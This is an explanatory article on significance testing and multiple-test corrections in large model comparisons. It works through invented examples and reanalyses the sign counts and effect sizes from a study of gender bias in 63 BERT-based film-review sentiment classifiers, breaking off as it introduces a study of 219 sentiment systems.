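# Statistical significance in large-scale model comparisons: corrections for multiple tests and counts of positive, zero and negative samples

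## Paired comparisons, p-values and corrections for many tests

A statistical significance test is a way to judge whether chance alone could plausibly have produced a pattern in data. Machine-learning researchers use these tests to check whether one model outperforms another, or whether a model treats two groups of people differently. These studies have grown large, and one paper may test dozens or hundreds of classifiers (programs that give each input a label or a score), each under several conditions, and report which differences are significant.

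The more tests a researcher runs, the more of them come out significant by chance. Statisticians have devised corrections for this, of which the best known is the Bonferroni correction. These corrections don't measure the size of a difference, so a real difference can remain significant after every correction and still be too small to matter. To judge size, a reader needs other figures, such as the average difference or a count of the inputs on which the model's output rose, stayed the same or fell.

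### One classifier and 1,000 texts

Suppose a company has a classifier that scores how positive a text's tone is, from 0 to 1. A researcher collects 1,000 texts, writes a male version ("he", "my uncle") and a female version ("she", "my aunt") of each, and runs both through the classifier. For each text, she subtracts the male score from the female score to get the sample difference, which is the change in a model's output on one input when only the tested condition changes. A text that scores 0.71 with "he" and 0.74 with "she" has a sample difference of +0.03.

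Some texts contain no gendered word, so their two versions are identical and their difference must be zero, which makes them structural zeros. Suppose the sign counts for 1,000 texts are 480 positive, 100 zero (all structural) and 420 negative. Suppose also that the 1,000 differences average +0.002, with a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 0.02.

A researcher wants to know whether the classifier favours female versions in general or only happened to do so in the texts she collected. Her null hypothesis is that the average difference over all the texts she might have collected is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as hers. She chooses a significance level α, usually 0.05, before looking at the data, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no larger than α. When the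 null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls at or below any threshold c with probability at most c (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). If she tests a true null hypothesis at α = 0.05, she therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it.

The usual way to get the p-value here is the paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the mean would vary from one batch of texts to the next:

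t = mean difference / (s / √n)

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of texts. The standard error is 0.02/√1000, or 0.00063, so t is 3.16 and the p-value is about 0.0016. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

The p-value of 0.0016 is calculated by assuming that the classifier is unbiased, so it cannot be read as a 0.16% chance that the classifier is unbiased. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) puts this misreading first in its list of problems with significance testing. A large p-value does not establish that the classifier is unbiased either, because a study with too few texts can produce one even when the classifier is biased.

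Pairing greatly reduces the standard error in this design. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, since some texts are glowing and others furious. If the researcher had scored 1,000 male texts and a different 1,000 female texts, the standard error of the gap would have been 0.3 × √(2/1000), or 0.0134, and a gap of 0.002 would have been far too small to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the identity behind the reduction: the variance of the differences equals the sum of the two separate variances minus twice the covariance of the paired scores. Two versions of one text share everything except the gendered words, so their scores rise and fall together, the covariance is large, and the standard error shrinks to about a twentieth of the unpaired figure.

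These methods treat the texts as independent draws from a wider population. Kotawala points out that without such a population, the gap on these particular items is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering and computer science students, warns against pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as independent. If a researcher makes 1,000 texts by putting 100 names into ten sentence templates, the number of independent observations may be closer to ten, and a standard error based on 1,000 is then much too small. Corrections for multiple tests do not fix this, because they rely on each p-value being valid.

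### The sign test and the Wilcoxon test

The paired t-test uses the average difference, so a difference of 0.2 on one text counts as much as differences of 0.002 on a hundred texts. The sign test uses only the sign of each difference. Its null hypothesis is that positive and negative differences are equally likely. If that is true, the number of positives follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

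The result of a sign test can depend on how zeros are handled. If the researcher drops her 100 zeros, she has 480 heads in 900 tosses, which is two standard deviations above the expected 450 and gives a p-value of about 0.046. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, prefers to split ties evenly between the two sides, because a tie supports the null hypothesis. She then has 530 heads in 1,000 tosses, which is 1.9 standard deviations above the expected 500 and gives a p-value of about 0.058. The result is therefore significant at 0.05 only if she drops the zeros, even though those texts could not have changed score. Dropping is the better choice for structural zeros, since a text with no gendered word gives no evidence about how the classifier responds to gender. Demšar's reasoning fits better when the wording changed but the score did not.

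The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the paired differences by absolute value, from smallest to largest, and sums the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. Larger differences count for more, but only according to their rank.

The three tests can disagree completely. If another classifier moves 600 texts up by 0.002 and 400 down by 0.003, the mean difference and t are both exactly zero, because the movements in each direction add up to 1.2. In the sign test, the 600 positives are more than six standard deviations above the expected 500. In the Wilcoxon test, the 400 negative differences take the top ranks because they are larger in absolute value. Their ranks add up to 320,200, against 180,300 for the positives, which is between seven and eight standard deviations from an even split, in the negative direction.

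Which test is right depends on the claim. The Wilcoxon test assumes, under its null hypothesis, that the differences are symmetric around zero, and these are not. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks for researchers who evaluate search engines and found that many confused the assumptions of both tests. The t-test needs the mean, not the data, to be roughly normally distributed, and averages of many independent values generally are. Asymmetry in the differences, however, does not go away as the sample grows.

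Demšar still recommends the Wilcoxon test, and Krishnamachari makes rank tests the default, with a caveat about symmetry. Demšar had small samples in mind, usually well under 30 data sets, which are too few to be sure that the mean is close to normally distributed. For a claim about the average over 1,000 texts, Urbano's argument is stronger. If the claim is about how many texts go up and how many go down, the sign test addresses it directly.

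### Many classifiers

Now let the researcher run the same 1,000 texts through 63 classifiers. Each test of one model under one condition is a comparison, and the set of comparisons over which she wants to control errors together is a family. (Researchers disagree about where a family ends.)

Suppose that none of the classifiers is biased and that the tests are independent. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, so m tests all avoid one with probability 0.95^m, and the chance of at least one false positive is

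1 − 0.95^m

This comes to 5% for one test, 40% for ten, 64% for twenty and 96% for 63. The probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests is called the family-wise error rate. When every null hypothesis is true and each test has a false positive rate of exactly 5%, the expected number of false positives in m tests is 0.05 × m, or about three for 63 tests and 36 for 720. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

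Bonferroni's remedy is to test each of the m comparisons at level α/m instead of α. The proof rests on the union bound, or Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Each of their p-values falls at or below α/m with probability at most α/m, and so

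P(at least one false positive) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

For 63 tests, the corrected significance level is 0.05/63, or 0.00079. The first classifier's p-value of 0.0016 is above this level, so its result is no longer significant after the correction.

This proof does not assume that the tests are independent, although some of the literature says the correction requires it. Demšar, repeating a remark from a 1997 paper by Salzberg, calls Bonferroni weak "since it supposes the independence of the hypotheses". *On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery* (2021) correctly says that the correction relies only on the union bound, and that other methods, such as Šidák's, restrict the dependence between tests. Šidák's method tests each of m comparisons at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is exact for independent tests. For 63 comparisons, the threshold is 0.00081 instead of 0.00079, a small gain given that independence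 is hard to check.

Dependence does change how much Bonferroni overcorrects. Take 63 true null hypotheses, each tested at 0.00079. If no two false positives could occur together, the family-wise error rate would be exactly 5%. With independent tests it is 4.9%. If the 63 classifiers are copies of one another, the tests all succeed or fail together and the rate is 0.08%, far below the intended 5%. *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* (2016) derives the same range for equally correlated tests, from the full Bonferroni correction at zero correlation to no correction as the correlation approaches one. Classifiers that share training data and are scored on the same texts probably lie somewhere in between. For them Bonferroni is still valid, but it is stricter than necessary and so misses some real biases.

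### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on five p-values

Holm's correction recovers some of that loss while still controlling the family-wise error rate. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2) and so on. She stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and rejects only the hypotheses before it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the p-value in position i with α × i/m. The researcher finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and rejects that hypothesis and every one with a smaller p-value. Five invented p-values at α = 0.05 show the difference.

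| Position | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four of the five p-values would be significant. Under Bonferroni, only 0.004 is. Under Holm, 0.012 is also significant because its threshold rises to 0.0125, and the researcher stops at 0.028, which is above its threshold. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, she starts with the largest p-value, finds 0.300 and 0.045 too large, and reaches 0.028, which is below its threshold of 0.030, so she rejects three hypotheses. This procedure can reject a hypothesis whose p-value is above its own threshold. If the third and fourth p-values had been 0.031 and 0.039, she would have rejected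 both hypotheses, even though 0.031 is above 0.030, because 0.039 is below its threshold of 0.040.

Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. Only false hypotheses come before the first true null hypothesis in the sorted list, and there are at most m − m₀ of them, so the threshold for that first true hypothesis is at most α/m₀. By the union bound, the chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most α. Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni and needs no further assumption, so the only reason to use plain Bonferroni is that one fixed threshold is easier to explain and to turn into confidence intervals.

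Benjamini–Hochberg offers a weaker guarantee. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher declares significant (zero when she declares none). If she applies it at 0.05 and reports 200 significant biases out of 720 tests, she should expect about ten of them to be false, but she can't tell which. The 5% is an average over many hypothetical studies, and the share in any one study may be higher. According to Hemerik, the guarantee holds when the p-values of the true null hypotheses are independent of each other and of the rest, or when the p-values are positively dependent in a particular way. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any dependence. For m tests, it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.28 for five tests. In the example, only the p-value of 0.004 remains significant.

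Krishnamachari recommends Benjamini–Hochberg to anyone who runs many tests and wants to report which came out positive. That suits a screening study, where someone will follow up each finding. An auditor who names a company's product as biased has more reason to control the family-wise error rate.

### What 720 tests cost

In a two-sided test, the critical value is the number of standard errors the mean difference must be from zero to be significant. The table gives the critical value for several family sizes under Bonferroni at α = 0.05, and the smallest significant mean difference if the standard deviation is 0.02, as in the invented case.

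| Tests in the family | Level for each test | Critical value | Smallest significant mean, 1,000 texts | Smallest significant mean, 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.0012 | 0.00012 |
| 63 | 0.00079 | 3.36 | 0.0021 | 0.00021 |
| 438 | 0.00011 | 3.86 | 0.0024 | 0.00024 |
| 720 | 0.00007 | 3.98 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |

Going from one test to 720 roughly doubles the critical value, and most of that increase comes with the first few dozen tests. The tails of the normal curve thin out so quickly that the critical value grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of tests. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. Kotawala calculates that with 40 tests, the critical value rises from 1.960 to about 3.227, and the sample needed for the same chance of detecting a given difference rises by a factor of about 2.11. The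 same calculation for 720 tests, with an 80% chance of detection, gives a factor of just under three.

More text is often easy to get. If the researcher scores 4,000 texts instead of 1,000 and finds the same mean and standard deviation, the classifier is no more biased than before, but t rises from 3.16 to 6.32. The result would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than 100 million tests.

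Benavoli and colleagues add that the exact null hypothesis is practically always false, since no two classifiers have perfectly equal accuracy. The average scores a neural network gives "he" and "she" probably also differ at least slightly, and with enough texts that difference will be significant after any correction for multiple tests.

### How large is the difference?

An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how strong the evidence is that it differs from zero. The simplest is the mean difference in the units of the model's output, here 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Krishnamachari advises authors to report this first, then a confidence interval, and the p-value last. The 95% interval for the first classifier runs from 0.0008 to 0.0032. A Bonferroni correction for 63 comparisons widens it to between −0.0001 and 0.0041, which includes zero.

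A difference of 0.002 is practical bias if it is large or frequent enough to change outcomes for the people affected, which depends on what the company does with the score. Suppose the company acts on every text that scores above 0.5, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A mean shift of 0.002 then moves a net two texts in 1,000 across the cutoff. More than two decisions in 1,000 change, because individual scores move by much more than 0.002 and in both directions. The texts on which the decision differs between the two versions are called discordant pairs. Some researchers agree beforehand on a range of differences too small to matter, called a region of practical equivalence, and judge the result against it.

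A standardised difference divides the mean difference by a standard deviation, so that readers can compare models with different output scales. The result depends on the choice of standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sample differences gives 0.002/0.02 = 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores themselves, as in Cohen's d, gives 0.002/0.3, or about 0.007, well below the 0.2 at which an effect is conventionally called "small". The first value is related to the test statistic by t = 0.1 × √n, so readers can calculate it from t and the number of texts, n, when a paper reports only its test results.

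Sign-based measures use the counts. The most common is

(positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

which runs from −1 to +1 and here equals 60/900, or 0.067. A close relative, the rank-biserial correlation, replaces the counts with the Wilcoxon rank sums. *PRISM*, a benchmark that compares language models with human peer reviewers, is a recent example of its use: *PRISM* (2026) prints it beside Holm-corrected Wilcoxon results. For the classifier that moved 600 texts up by 0.002 and 400 down by 0.003, the sign-based measure is +0.2, the rank-biserial correlation −0.28 and the mean difference zero. A reader who sees only one of these will come away with the wrong picture.

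The sign-based ratio also leaves out the zeros. A classifier with 9 positive differences, 1 negative and 990 zeros has a ratio of 0.8, which suggests a severe and consistent bias even though its output did not change for 99% of the texts. Dividing by all 1,000 texts gives 0.008, but that is too low if most of the zeros are structural, meaning that the change of wording left those texts unaltered and so they could not have shown a bias. Reporting all three counts and the number of texts altered would let readers judge how many of the zeros are structural.

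## Sixty-three BERT sentiment classifiers and their sign counts

The invented example above follows the design of *Gender Bias in BERT* (Jentzsch and Turan, 2022), which measured how much sentiment classifiers' scores change when every gendered word in a film review is made male or female. Jentzsch and Turan made 63 comparisons, corrected for multiple tests and reported the sign counts for each one. The language models date from 2018 and 2019 and are long out of date, but the appendix has enough figures for a reader to redo much of the statistics.

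### Film reviews in a male and a female version

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model like this, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned seven public models to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative: DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, and the base and large sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They trained on 25,000 reviews and tested on another 25,000. Each classifier gave a review a score from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

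For the bias test, they rewrote each of the 25,000 test reviews twice, making all the gendered words male in one version and female in the other. They did this with three word lists, called "pro" (five pairs of pronouns), "weat" (17 pairs modelled on an earlier word-association test) and "all" (341 pairs). They also prepared the training reviews in three ways. In the "original" condition they left the gendered words alone, in "R" they removed them, and in "mix" they trained on a male and a female version of every review, which doubled the training set to 50,000.

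Three word lists and three kinds of training text make nine conditions, so seven models make 63 comparisons. There were fewer than 63 classifiers because the word list matters only at the test stage in the "original" condition, where each model needs one classifier for three comparisons. Jentzsch and Turan's published code, *bias-bert*, lists seven training specifications for each model, which makes 49 classifiers.

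Their sample difference is the male score minus the female score, the reverse of the invented example, so a positive difference means that the male version scored higher. They report the mean difference, which they call total bias, and the mean absolute difference, which they call absolute bias. They chose the Wilcoxon signed-rank test because they could not assume that the scores were normally distributed. One, two and three stars mark p-values below 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 after a Bonferroni correction. They don't state how many comparisons they corrected for. If it was all 63, the uncorrected p-value had to be below 0.00079 for one star and below 0.000016 for three.

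Of the 63 comparisons, 57 have three stars, which Jentzsch and Turan call highly significant. Going by the sign of the mean, 41 of these favoured the male versions and 16 the female. Jentzsch and Turan name five of the six exceptions in the text, and the sixth, BERT-large mix-pro, has one star in the appendix. They are therefore wrong to conclude that the bias is highly significant in all the classifiers. Among reviews whose score changed, the mean absolute difference ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0172. They report the sign counts "to indicate effect sizes" and warn that the large sample probably contributed to the high significance, which does "not necessarily correspond to the effect size".

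### Two column headings that appear to be swapped

The appendix has three columns of counts, headed N < 0, N = 0 and N > 0. The numbers under N > 0 behave like counts of reviews that contain no word from the word list, which should be the same for every classifier and fall as the list grows. They hardly change from one classifier to the next, and are usually about 8,700 with the pronoun list, 6,690 with the 17-pair list and 4,240 with the 341-pair list. A count of positive differences should vary a great deal between a small DistilBERT and a large ALBERT.

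The headings N = 0 and N > 0 also appear to be swapped when checked against the means. Jentzsch and Turan print each mean twice, once over all 25,000 reviews and once over only those with a non-zero difference. The first mean divided by the second should equal the share of reviews with a non-zero difference. For ALBERT-large original-all, the mean absolute difference is 0.0143 over all reviews and 0.0172 over the non-zero ones, a ratio of 0.83. The non-zero share is also 0.83 if the 4,311 reviews under N > 0 are the zeros, but 0.38 if the 15,594 under N = 0 are. The workshop version of 2022 and the version posted in 2023 have the same headings.

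The swapped zero and positive headings matter to anyone who uses the counts as effect sizes. With the headings corrected, BERT-base original-all scored the male version higher in 15,527 reviews and the female version higher in 5,233, and gave both the same score in 4,240. The printed headings give the same 5,233 negative differences but 15,527 zeros and 4,240 positive differences, which would mean that changing the gender left most scores unchanged and slightly favoured the female version in the rest. All the counts below use the corrected headings.

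The corrected columns also limit the number of structural zeros. A review that the rewriting leaves unchanged has a difference of zero for every classifier, so a word list cannot leave more reviews unchanged than its smallest zero count. The smallest counts are 8,693 for the pronouns, 6,685 for the 17 pairs and 4,239 for the 341 pairs. The pronoun list therefore changed at least 16,307 reviews, and the longest list changed at least 20,761.

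### Four comparisons

The table shows four of the 63 comparisons. The means cover only reviews whose score moved.

| Comparison | Female version higher | No difference | Male version higher | Mean difference | Mean absolute difference | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base mix-pro | 8,682 | 8,706 | 7,612 | −0.0002 | 0.0021 | 3 |
| ALBERT-large original-pro | 2,120 | 8,805 | 14,075 | +0.0086 | 0.0086 | 3 |
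| BERT-base mix-weat | 6,421 | 11,444 | 7,135 | −0.0002 | 0.0027 | 3 |
| BERT-large mix-pro | 4,961 | 14,811 | 5,228 | +0.0011 | 0.0035 | 1 |

RoBERTa-base mix-pro and ALBERT-large original-pro both have three stars for significance, but their biases are very different. For RoBERTa, the female version scored higher in 53.3% of the reviews where the two versions' scores differed, and the average advantage was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ALBERT, the male version scored higher in 86.9% of such reviews, and the average advantage was about 40 times as large.

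The ALBERT mean difference equals the mean absolute difference to four decimal places, so the differences in favour of the female version must be tiny. Given the rounding, those 2,120 differences average less than 0.0004, while the 14,075 in favour of the male version average about 0.01. When the classifier scores the two versions noticeably differently, it nearly always scores the male version higher.

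For RoBERTa, the positive and negative differences each average about 0.002 in size, so the mean is small because they largely cancel out. The paper refers to a standard deviation, but the tables don't include one, so a reader cannot calculate a t statistic. However, a standard deviation around zero is never smaller than the mean absolute difference, so the mean difference is at most roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

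### What 16,300 changed reviews can detect

Take a sign test on the pronoun list, with about 16,300 changed reviews and no other zeros. If the two versions were equally likely to score higher, the share of reviews won by the male version would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√16,300, or 0.39 percentage points. An uncorrected test at 0.05 flags any majority that is at least 1.96 standard deviations from an even split:

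50% + 1.96 × 0.39% = 50.8%

This is a margin of about 250 reviews out of 16,300. Dividing the significance level by 63 raises the critical value to 3.36 and the required majority to 51.3%, a margin of about 430 reviews. A classifier needs a majority of 51.7% to get three stars after the correction.

The same test on each of the 63 sets of sign counts gives 60 significant results without a correction and 56 with a Bonferroni correction. The four that lose significance have majorities between 50.8% and 51.4%. Only 29 of the 63 sets have a majority larger than 60%. For identifying lopsided classifiers, the 60% threshold is much more useful than the correction, though it is arbitrary.

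### When the mean and the counts disagree

Jentzsch and Turan classify BERT-base mix-weat as favouring the female versions of reviews because its mean score difference is −0.0002. But the male version scored higher in 7,135 reviews and the female version in only 6,421, so the male version won in 52.6% of the reviews where the scores differed. That majority would easily be significant in a sign test, even after Bonferroni correction.

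The two results are consistent because the male version scores higher more often, but by a smaller average margin. These margins can be estimated from the table. If n scores moved, with mean difference m and mean absolute difference a, the positive differences add up to n(a + m)/2 and the negative ones, in absolute value, to n(a − m)/2. Here the 7,135 positive differences add up to about 16.9, an average of 0.0024, and the 6,421 negative ones to about 19.7, an average of 0.0031.

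The conflict is sharper for ALBERT-base original-all. The male version scored higher in 11,645 reviews and the female version in 9,112, a 56.1% majority for the male version, but the mean difference is −0.0023. By the same calculation, the differences in favour of the male version average 0.006 and those in favour of the female version 0.013. The Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis requires the differences to be symmetric around zero, and these clearly are not, so a significant result may reflect their asymmetry as much as any shift in one direction.

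In five of the 57 highly significant comparisons, the mean is negative but the counts show a male majority. The study's tally of 41 male and 16 female would therefore become 46 and 11 if it were based on the counts. Which tally is appropriate depends on the claim, as does the choice of test. The significance stars don't indicate which to use, because a two-sided Wilcoxon p-value doesn't show the direction of a difference.

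The word list can even change which gender a classifier favours. The BERT-large "original" classifier favours female versions with the pronoun list (63% of moved reviews) and the 17-pair list (56%), but male versions with the 341-pair list (56%). All three results are highly significant.

### Zeros in the Wilcoxon test, and Pratt's method

BERT-large mix-pro has 14,811 zeros, of which at most 8,693 are structural, so in more than 6,100 reviews the pronouns changed but the score did not. Jentzsch and Turan don't explain these extra zeros. Two different inputs rarely give a neural network exactly the same output, so rounding is a likely cause, for instance if scores were too close to 0 or 1 for the stored numbers to show the change. Extra zeros on this scale appear in the "mix" comparisons for DistilBERT and BERT, but hardly at all for RoBERTa.

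The study's main table leaves out every zero, so the extra zeros distort its means. For BERT-large and the pronoun list, the table gives a mean absolute difference of 0.0031 after training on the original reviews and 0.0035 after training on mixed ones, as if mixing had made the classifier slightly more sensitive to gender. The best denominator is the number of reviews that the rewriting changed, which is 16,307 here. With that denominator for both classifiers, the mean falls from 0.0031 to 0.0022.

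Zeros also affect the significance test. When Wilcoxon developed it, he recommended discarding pairs with identical values, as GraphPad's *How to handle rows where the before and after values are identical* explains. The statistician John Pratt showed in 1959 that this can lead to absurd results. His example has thirteen values:

0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

If the analyst discards the zero, the only negative value has rank 12 out of 12, and the one-sided p-value for a positive shift is 70/4,096, or 0.017. If every value were 0.5 lower, the former zero would be −0.5 and would be included in the test with rank 1, raising every other rank by one. The p-value would then fall to 109/8,192, or 0.013, so the evidence for a positive shift would be stronger even though every value was lower.

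Pratt's method ranks the zeros with the other values, then leaves them out of the rank sums. In the example, the zero takes rank 1, the other values take ranks 2 to 13, and the p-value is 49/4,096, or 0.012. Lowering every value by 0.5 then raises the p-value to 0.013, as it should.

Statistical software differs in how it handles zeros. SciPy, a widely used Python library, discards them by default and offers Pratt's method as an option. JMP's *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* (2020) describes an adjustment for zeros that follows Pratt. GraphPad Prism discarded zeros up to version 5 and has since offered a choice. Conover's *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compared the efficiency of the two methods and found that each is better in some situations.

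In comparisons of rewritten texts, the kind of zero matters more than the general merits of either method. GraphPad considers it intuitive that data should not be ignored, which is a good reason to keep a review whose pronouns changed but whose score did not. This reason does not apply to structural zeros, so an analyst should remove them first and then apply Pratt's method to the remaining zeros. None of these programs can identify structural zeros on its own, because they look like any other zero in a column of differences.

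The choice could change one result in this study. Pratt's method adds the number of zeros, k, to the rank of every non-zero difference. This gives

Pratt's signed-rank sum = Wilcoxon's signed-rank sum + k × (positives − negatives)

With many zeros, the second term dominates and the test comes close to a sign test. If all 14,811 zeros in BERT-large mix-pro are ranked, the nonzero differences get ranks 14,812 to 25,000, so the largest counts only 1.7 times as much as the smallest.

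Jentzsch and Turan don't state how they treated zeros. If they used SciPy's default, corrected for 63 tests and found a rank sum in the male direction, like the mean and the counts, then one star means that the Wilcoxon statistic was between 3.36 and 3.78 standard deviations from zero. Under Pratt's method, it would be between 3.1 and 3.3 with only the 6,118 extra zeros in the ranking, and between 2.9 and 3.1 with all the zeros. Both ranges are below the 3.36 that Bonferroni requires, so the comparison would lose its star. The comparisons with three stars and few extra zeros are safer. For RoBERTa-base mix-pro, even the sign test gives 8.4 standard deviations.

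### The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation

The effect size that belongs with the Wilcoxon test is the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation. If T₊ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences and T₋ the sum for the negative ones, it is

r = (T₊ − T₋) / (T₊ + T₋)

The rank-biserial correlation r, like the ratio based on the counts, runs from −1 to +1. Suppose four reviews have differences of +0.001, +0.002, −0.003 and +0.005. Their ranks by magnitude are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so T₊ is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, T₋ is 3 and r is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The ratio based on the counts is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The rank-biserial correlation is lower because the one negative difference is larger in magnitude than two of the three positive ones.

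Jentzsch and Turan print neither the rank sums nor r, but the stars set limits on it. When the analyst discards zeros and n differences remain, the Wilcoxon statistic in standard deviations, z, and the correlation are related by

r ≈ 1.155 × z / √n

With 16,300 differences, three stars require a z of at least 4.32, which gives an r of at least 0.04. The weakest result that the study could call highly significant on the pronoun list therefore has 52% of the total rank sum in one direction and 48% in the other. BERT-base mix-pro has no star and 15,299 non-zero differences, so its r must be below about 0.03.

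The strongest results are far above this floor. For ALBERT-large original-pro, the ratio based on the counts is 0.74. If each of the 2,120 negative differences were smaller in magnitude than every positive one, r would be 0.97. The negative differences are tiny on average, which suggests that the true r is not far below 0.97. Three stars cover everything from 0.04 to somewhere near 0.97, so a column of r values would have told readers a good deal more.

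Like the sign counts, the rank-biserial correlation has the weakness of having no units. Multiplying or dividing every difference by 100 leaves r unchanged. A classifier that raises the score of every male version by 0.000001 has an r of exactly 1.

### An effect of balanced training that the stars hide

Jentzsch and Turan reasoned that if the bias comes from the film reviews, removing or balancing the gendered words in training should reduce it. They found no considerable effect. Almost every comparison stayed significant, and the sizes of the differences changed little, with no clear pattern. They concluded that the bias more probably comes from the pretrained models.

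The sign counts show a somewhat different pattern. The table shows averages over the 21 comparisons for each kind of training text. "Net difference" is the absolute value of the mean difference, and "majority" is the share of moved reviews that favored the more often favored gender.

| Training text | Mean absolute difference | Net difference | Majority | Comparisons without three stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
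| Original | 0.0059 | 0.0031 | 65.8% | 0 of 21 |
| Gendered words removed | 0.0050 | 0.0022 | 62.6% | 0 of 21 |
| Male and female versions mixed | 0.0049 | 0.0011 | 54.8% | 6 of 21 |

The absolute differences stayed about the same after mixed training, but they split much more evenly between the two genders, and the net difference fell by almost two thirds. All six comparisons without three stars come from mixed training. The two ALBERT models, which have the largest biases, are not the cause of the low average majority, because it is about as low without them.

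This doesn't overturn Jentzsch and Turan's conclusion about pretrained models, since the classifiers still react to gendered words after mixed training, but it suggests that balancing the training text removed much of the consistent preference for one gender. Jentzsch and Turan point out that the mixed training sets were twice as large, which could explain some of the change. The significance stars hide the pattern because, with this many reviews, majorities of 55% and 66% both get three stars.

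### Flipped labels and repeated training

Sign counts don't measure the size of the differences, so they should be reported with the mean absolute difference. Jentzsch and Turan report both, along with the means over all reviews. They don't report how many reviews changed label from positive to negative when the gender changed. On a site that shows only the label, these discordant pairs are the bias that matters in practice.

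If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that the cutoff of 0.5 falls between a review's two scores would equal the distance between them. The expected share of flipped labels would then be the mean absolute difference over all reviews. This gives a rough estimate of about 30 flips in 25,000 reviews for RoBERTa-base mix-pro, about 140 for ALBERT-large original-pro and about 360 for ALBERT-large original-all, the largest in the study. Fine-tuned classifiers' scores often cluster near 0 and 1, and if these do, there would probably be fewer flips, but an exact count would require the individual scores.

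The p-values also do not account for differences between training runs. Fine-tuning involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples, so two classifiers built from the same model and the same reviews will not be identical. The Wilcoxon test treats the reviews as the sample and the classifier as fixed. A tiny p-value is therefore evidence that this particular classifier would show the same bias on other reviews of the same kind, but not that a second BERT-large, fine-tuned again from the start, would show it too.

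When BERT-large was trained on the original reviews, the female version scored higher in 63% of the reviews whose scores differed on the pronoun test. When it was trained on reviews without pronouns, the male version scored higher in 83%. Both results have three stars. Removing the pronouns may have caused the reversal, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. With one classifier in each condition, there is no way to tell. Correcting for multiple tests can't help, because the tests didn't sample the variation between training runs.

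Jentzsch and Turan retrained classifiers for 21 conditions with batch sizes of 32, 16 and 8 (the number of examples processed at once) and report no sign that the biases differed. They give no figures for these runs, so a reader cannot compare the spread between runs with the differences between models, and their finding that larger models have larger biases needs that comparison. Averaged over nine conditions, the mean absolute difference rises with model size in all three families: from 0.0040 for BERT-base to 0.0063 for BERT-large, from 0.0028 to 0.0034 for RoBERTa and from 0.0074 to 0.0095 for ALBERT. The RoBERTa gap is small enough that a second training run might close it.

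The ALBERT-base classifier trained on the original reviews also looks like a poor training run. The appendix lists its test accuracy as 69.3%, below the 77% to 84% range given in the text. It is used in three of the 63 comparisons, including ALBERT-base original-all, where the mean and the counts disagree most sharply. Across all 63 comparisons, less accurate classifiers tended to have larger absolute biases (correlation −0.48). The calculation counts each "original" classifier three times, which makes the correlation look better supported than it is.

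A significant difference between the two versions can have causes other than gender. The 341-pair list includes "god", "count", "giant", "host" and "beard", and Jentzsch and Turan turned "guy" into "gal" and "feminism" into "masculism" for lack of better counterparts. An unusual word may shift a score because it is rare in film reviews. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that factors other than gender may affect the scores of individual words. The pronoun list avoids most of these problems, and its mean absolute differences are the smallest in almost all conditions.

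## Two hundred and nineteen sentiment systems tested for gender and race bias

Jentzsch and Turan tested a few dozen classifiers on thousands of film reviews each. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems on far fewer samples. They tested each system separately for gender bias and race bias, using at most 1,584 sentence pairs per test.

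The systems, which predate BERT, were entries in SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition for predicting emotions in tweets. Fifty teams took part. Each entry scored tweets from 0 to 1 for one of five qualities: anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the writer's mood is). The organisers also had the teams run their systems on a second test set, and explained its purpose only after the competition.

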